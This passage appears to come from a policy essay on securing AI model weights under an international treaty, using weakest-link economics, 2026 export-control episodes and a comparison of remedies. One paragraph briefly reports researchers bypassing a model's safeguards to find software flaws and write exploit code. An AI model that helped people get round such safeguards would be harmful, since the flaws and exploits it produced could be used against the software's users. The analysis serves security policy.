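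Weights don't follow this rule exactly, because a well-protected holder can lose them too. Suppose five holders keep copies of the same model. Four of them each have a 2% chance of losing it to a thief in a given year, and the fifth has a 20% chance. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.98⁴ × 0.80) = 26.2%

| Change | Yearly chance of at least one theft |
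|---|---|
| None | 26.2% |
| One strong holder halves its risk to 1% | 25.5% |
| All four strong holders cut their risk to zero | 20.0% |
| The weak holder halves its risk to 10% | 17.0% |

Over a five-year pause, halving the weak holder's risk would lower the chance of a theft from 78% to 61%, a larger reduction than making the other four perfectly secure would bring. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls such situations "weaker link" and treats Hirshleifer's rule as the extreme case.

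The result assumes that the thefts are independent, which they wouldn't be if all five holders used the same security product. In the extreme case, any attack that works on a strong holder also works on the weak one, so the yearly chance of a theft is exactly 20% and the strong holders' extra efforts add nothing, as in Hirshleifer's rule. The strong holders' 2% may also be low partly because thieves can steal the same file more easily from the weak holder. Halving the weak holder's risk might therefore help less than the table suggests, because some thieves could switch to the strong holders.

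There is some reason to hope that holders would fix the problem themselves, because nobody can leave the work to others when the smallest contribution decides the result. Hirshleifer therefore expected people to under-contribute less in this case than when contributions add up. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this in experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

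That hope weakens when the parties differ. The economist Hal Varian showed in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that, under Hirshleifer's rule, the party that gains least from protection relative to its cost sets the level for everyone. Suppose two countries each value keeping a model safe at 10 units, and each unit of effort costs country A 1 and country B 4. If both put in *x* units of effort, the chance of keeping the model safe is 1 − e⁻ˣ. Country A would like to raise that chance to 90%, but B stops at 60%. Any further effort by A would be wasted, so A stops there too.

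The two countries' combined gain is highest at 75%. Moving from 60% to 75% would leave A 1.03 units better off after its costs and B 0.38 units worse off. B has no reason to agree unless A pays it. A payment of half a unit would leave both better off, which is the basic argument for security assistance.

### Which assets depend on the weakest holder

The calculation applies wherever several parties hold the same model. For example, a treaty body could keep copies of a model in international custody at several sites, or allies could train a model together and give it to licensed companies in each country. Some commercial models may already qualify. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the ways to access Fable 5, so copies are probably on servers in many places.

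When holders have different models, each one's risk of theft has to be weighted by the harm its model could do. Suppose the four strong holders each have a 2% annual risk of losing a different frontier model, whose theft would do 100 units of harm, and the weak holder has a 20% risk of losing an old model whose theft would do 5. The expected harm each year is then 8 units from the strong holders together and 1 from the weak one, so extra protection for the strong holders is now worth more. The weak holder's risk would matter as much as one strong holder's only if its model were a tenth as harmful as a frontier model.

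Two developers may also have different models with the same dangerous capability. If the treaty is meant to keep that capability from outsiders, it makes little difference which model a thief gets, so the security of the less secure developer matters most.

Weaker security among some signatories affects how many countries should join. Varian found that when parties' costs differ and security depends on whoever makes the least effort, protection falls as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a party for which effort is very expensive. This is a reason to limit weights to a small group of holders. Chip rules work better with wide membership, since developers could move to any country that stayed out. One treaty could do both if most members count their chips and only a few hold dangerous models.

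### When the thief has signed the treaty

The states best able to steal weights are likely to be members of the agreement, rather than the outsiders considered so far. In Finke's scenario, for example, the NATO countries and China sign, while weaker states may stay out. The agreement would then include some of the world's most capable intelligence services, and both the NATO side and China would have frontier models.

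Varian's analysis of attackers assumes that success depends on the difference between the defender's effort and the attacker's. If the defender's costs are lower relative to its benefits than the attacker's are, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the attacker's costs are relatively lower, the defender has to do all it can and the attacker keeps trying. A small country that holds a copy of an American model for its hospitals would probably be in the second position against the Chinese intelligence services. It would also give them an easier way to get the model than attacking its American developer.

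Negotiators could ban the theft of model weights, but there is little reason to expect a promise alone to hold. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for the benefit of its companies. Security firms reported fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, although the decline had begun earlier. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The agreement also covered only theft for commercial advantage, so a government that stole an AI model could have said it did so for its armed forces.

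A ban on stealing model weights is weak if victims rarely notice thefts. If they discover one theft in ten, a government that would gain 1 unit from an undiscovered theft has reason to try unless it would lose more than 9 units from a discovered one. Finke assumes that members can't switch off one another's AI infrastructure and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations, which an undiscovered theft doesn't damage.

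A more workable rule would ban holding or running another member's weights, however the holder got them. Investigators would then need to find the file or recognise the model, but not prove who broke in. Members could agree on a consequence in advance, such as releasing the victim from the training cap until it had regained its lead. But a government that wanted to leave might then make a false accusation, so an outside panel would need to examine the evidence.

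Banning all spying on AI projects would remove a means of checking compliance. In their 1972 arms-control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means each used to check on the other. IFP expects intelligence agencies to play a large role if governments sign an AI deal before better verification technology is ready. It wants American agencies to track foreign chips through intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and supply-chain records.

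Satellites and supply-chain records can reveal a data centre without giving anyone access to its files, but an intruder who breaks into its network to read the training schedule may also be able to copy the model. A treaty could protect outside observation and forbid intrusion into systems that hold weights, but each side would lose some of its best evidence about what the other was training.

The same conflict arises when one member helps another with security. Isolated networks, strict staff vetting and limits on outgoing data protect weights from theft, but they also keep foreign intelligence services from learning about a secret training run. If American specialists taught a Chinese laboratory to meet SL5, China could use the same methods at an undeclared site.

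Some security assistance is less useful for hiding a covert project. A hardware limit on outgoing data at a declared site does nothing to hide the site, and inspectors could check the device. Training in how to find hidden surveillance equipment would be much more useful to a covert project. A helper could therefore provide only equipment for declared sites and require the recipient to let inspectors see how it uses the equipment. General security knowledge would still spread, and RAND has already published much of it.

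### Where rules failed in 2026

American attempts to control who can use AI models suggest how rules fail at their weakest point, but they are only indirect evidence about protecting weights because they concerned access to models as a service.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from the models, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described this as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. It warned businesses that the order could also apply to foreign staff who used the models indirectly, through office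 software or AI agents that passed on their requests.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and reported that several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If its findings were right, the order cut off one source of an ability that people could still get elsewhere, including from a Chinese developer.

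Officials lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

In July the Financial Times found a different gap. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies confirmed they were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, explained that the list restricts the Defense Department's own purchases, and that export law did not restrict the subsidiaries' access to AI.

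Each developer set its own rules. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*, Anthropic refused Chinese firms and their foreign subsidiaries. Google served customers in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbade distillation. OpenAI blocked mainland China but accepted some Chinese-owned firms in places where it could monitor them, saying that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". It had suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. A customer Anthropic turned away could still try the other two, so a restricted firm's access depended largely on the most permissive seller.

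The Atlantic Council compares this with the trade in spyware, software for secretly monitoring someone's phone or computer. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to their shared export controls, but some countries never joined and others enforced the rules loosely. When one country tightened its controls, sellers set up subsidiaries in another. The Israeli firm QuaDream, for instance, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. The think tank therefore recommends regulating the whole network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors, and watching for founders who reappear under a new company name.

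Chips had already taken a similar route. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States restricted exports to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could rent time there on chips they couldn't buy. IFP reports that the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 this way, on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand.

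The November rule on renting computing power closes much of this gap. The licence requirement for chips in a data centre depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it is the same for a Chinese firm and that firm's Singapore subsidiary. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule also covers access through intermediaries and groups of linked data centres. Chip sellers must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.

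But the same rule removed the American export control written for model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that officials never enforced. The government now has a detailed rule for data centres in Singapore that rent large clusters to Chinese firms, but no longer has a specific rule for companies that send a frontier model's weights to Singapore.

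Governments can also trade away ownership rules in negotiations. In September 2025, the Commerce Department adopted a broader rule extending some export restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties, but it soon suspended the rule for a year. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the department extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 to match the trade truce with China. The rule relies on the Commerce and Treasury departments' lists, so even in force it might not cover subsidiaries of a company that appears only on the Pentagon's list. Governments could trade away a security standard in an AI treaty just as easily, unless changing it required every member's consent.

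### Comparing the remedies

The five-holder example gives a rough idea of what each remedy could achieve.

| Remedy | Change in the example | Yearly chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 26.2% |
| Paid assistance | The weak holder halves its risk | 17.0% |
| Minimum standard | No holder has a risk above 5% | 12.4% |
| Hosted access for the weak holder | It gives up its copy and uses another holder's | 7.8% |
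| A single host | One strong holder keeps the only copy | 2.0% |

A minimum standard is the most obvious remedy, and Varian's work suggests how to write one. He considers a rule that makes a party pay for a failure only if it fell short of a set level of care. Making parties pay regardless of care doesn't work in general when everyone's security depends on whoever makes the least effort. One reason is that a party certain of full compensation has little reason to protect its own copy, and neglecting it would undo everyone else's work. Under a treaty, a fault-based rule would also let a holder that met the standard and still lost its weights report the theft without being punished. Governments badly need such reports, and penalising every victim would discourage them.

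By these figures, having fewer holders is safer, but the burden falls mostly on the countries that give up their copies. They could use the model through a host, but the June order is a strong argument against relying on one. Foreign customers lost Fable for 19 days because of a decision in which their governments had no say. A treaty could forbid a host to cut off members without notice, or place a second copy in another country. With two hosts that both have strong security, the yearly chance of theft would rise from 2% to about 4%, which may be an acceptable risk for a service that neither host can withdraw alone. Hosted users could still distill the model or misuse it, so the host would have to check customers as carefully as the November rule requires of data centres.

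Peer inspection doesn't lower the risk directly, but it shows whether a holder of model weights has done what it promised. Nuclear power companies already use it through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which they founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl accident and whose members review one another's plants in confidence. They all want to avoid accidents, and a reviewer gains nothing from finding a weakness at another company's reactor. An American reviewer might well gain from finding one at a Chinese AI laboratory, so specialists from countries without frontier developers could do the reviews instead and tell the other signatories only whether the site had passed.

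Paid assistance has the most relevant precedent. In 1991 Congress created the Nunn-Lugar programme to help the collapsing Soviet Union secure and dismantle its weapons. The United States paid for safer transport and storage of warheads and for the destruction of missiles, bombers and submarines. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent the warheads on their territory to Russia. The programme therefore improved security and reduced the number of countries with Soviet nuclear weapons from four to one.

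The United States had good reason to pay for securing Soviet warheads, because a stolen one could have ended up in an American city. A leaked Chinese model could also harm Americans. Even so, Russia restricted American access to its most sensitive sites, and in 2013 it let the main agreement on this aid lapse. A similar programme for AI would probably face more suspicion, because a foreign engineer who installs a security device could also learn how to defeat it. When the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons after 2001, Pakistani officials reportedly worried that American devices might contain a hidden off-switch.

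Giving money and published designs would raise less suspicion than giving equipment. The richer country could pay for hardware that the recipient builds itself, releasing each instalment after a neutral reviewer confirms that the site works as designed. This would suit a smaller ally that insists on its own copy of a shared model. The United States and China both have enough money for security, so assistance between them would mean sharing knowledge, which carries the risk of concealment.

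### Measuring the weak link

All the probabilities in this example are invented, and governments would need real ones to choose among the remedies. Mock thefts, which companies could commission to test their own defences, would supply them if one expert team attacked every proposed holder's site with the same budget, tools and time limit. If one or two sites failed quickly and the rest withstood the attack, assistance or hosted access would be worth paying for. If the team got into every site, a common standard at the current level would achieve little, and the safest choice would be to hold as few copies as possible.

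A ban on stealing weights needs a separate trial, because the test team can't show how a real intelligence service would respond to a treaty. The United States and China could promise not to steal weights for one year while developers in both countries planted decoy models in their networks and recorded every attempt to reach them. A sharp fall in attempts from the other country would suggest that the promise had some effect, though the best spies might instead have become better at recognising decoys.
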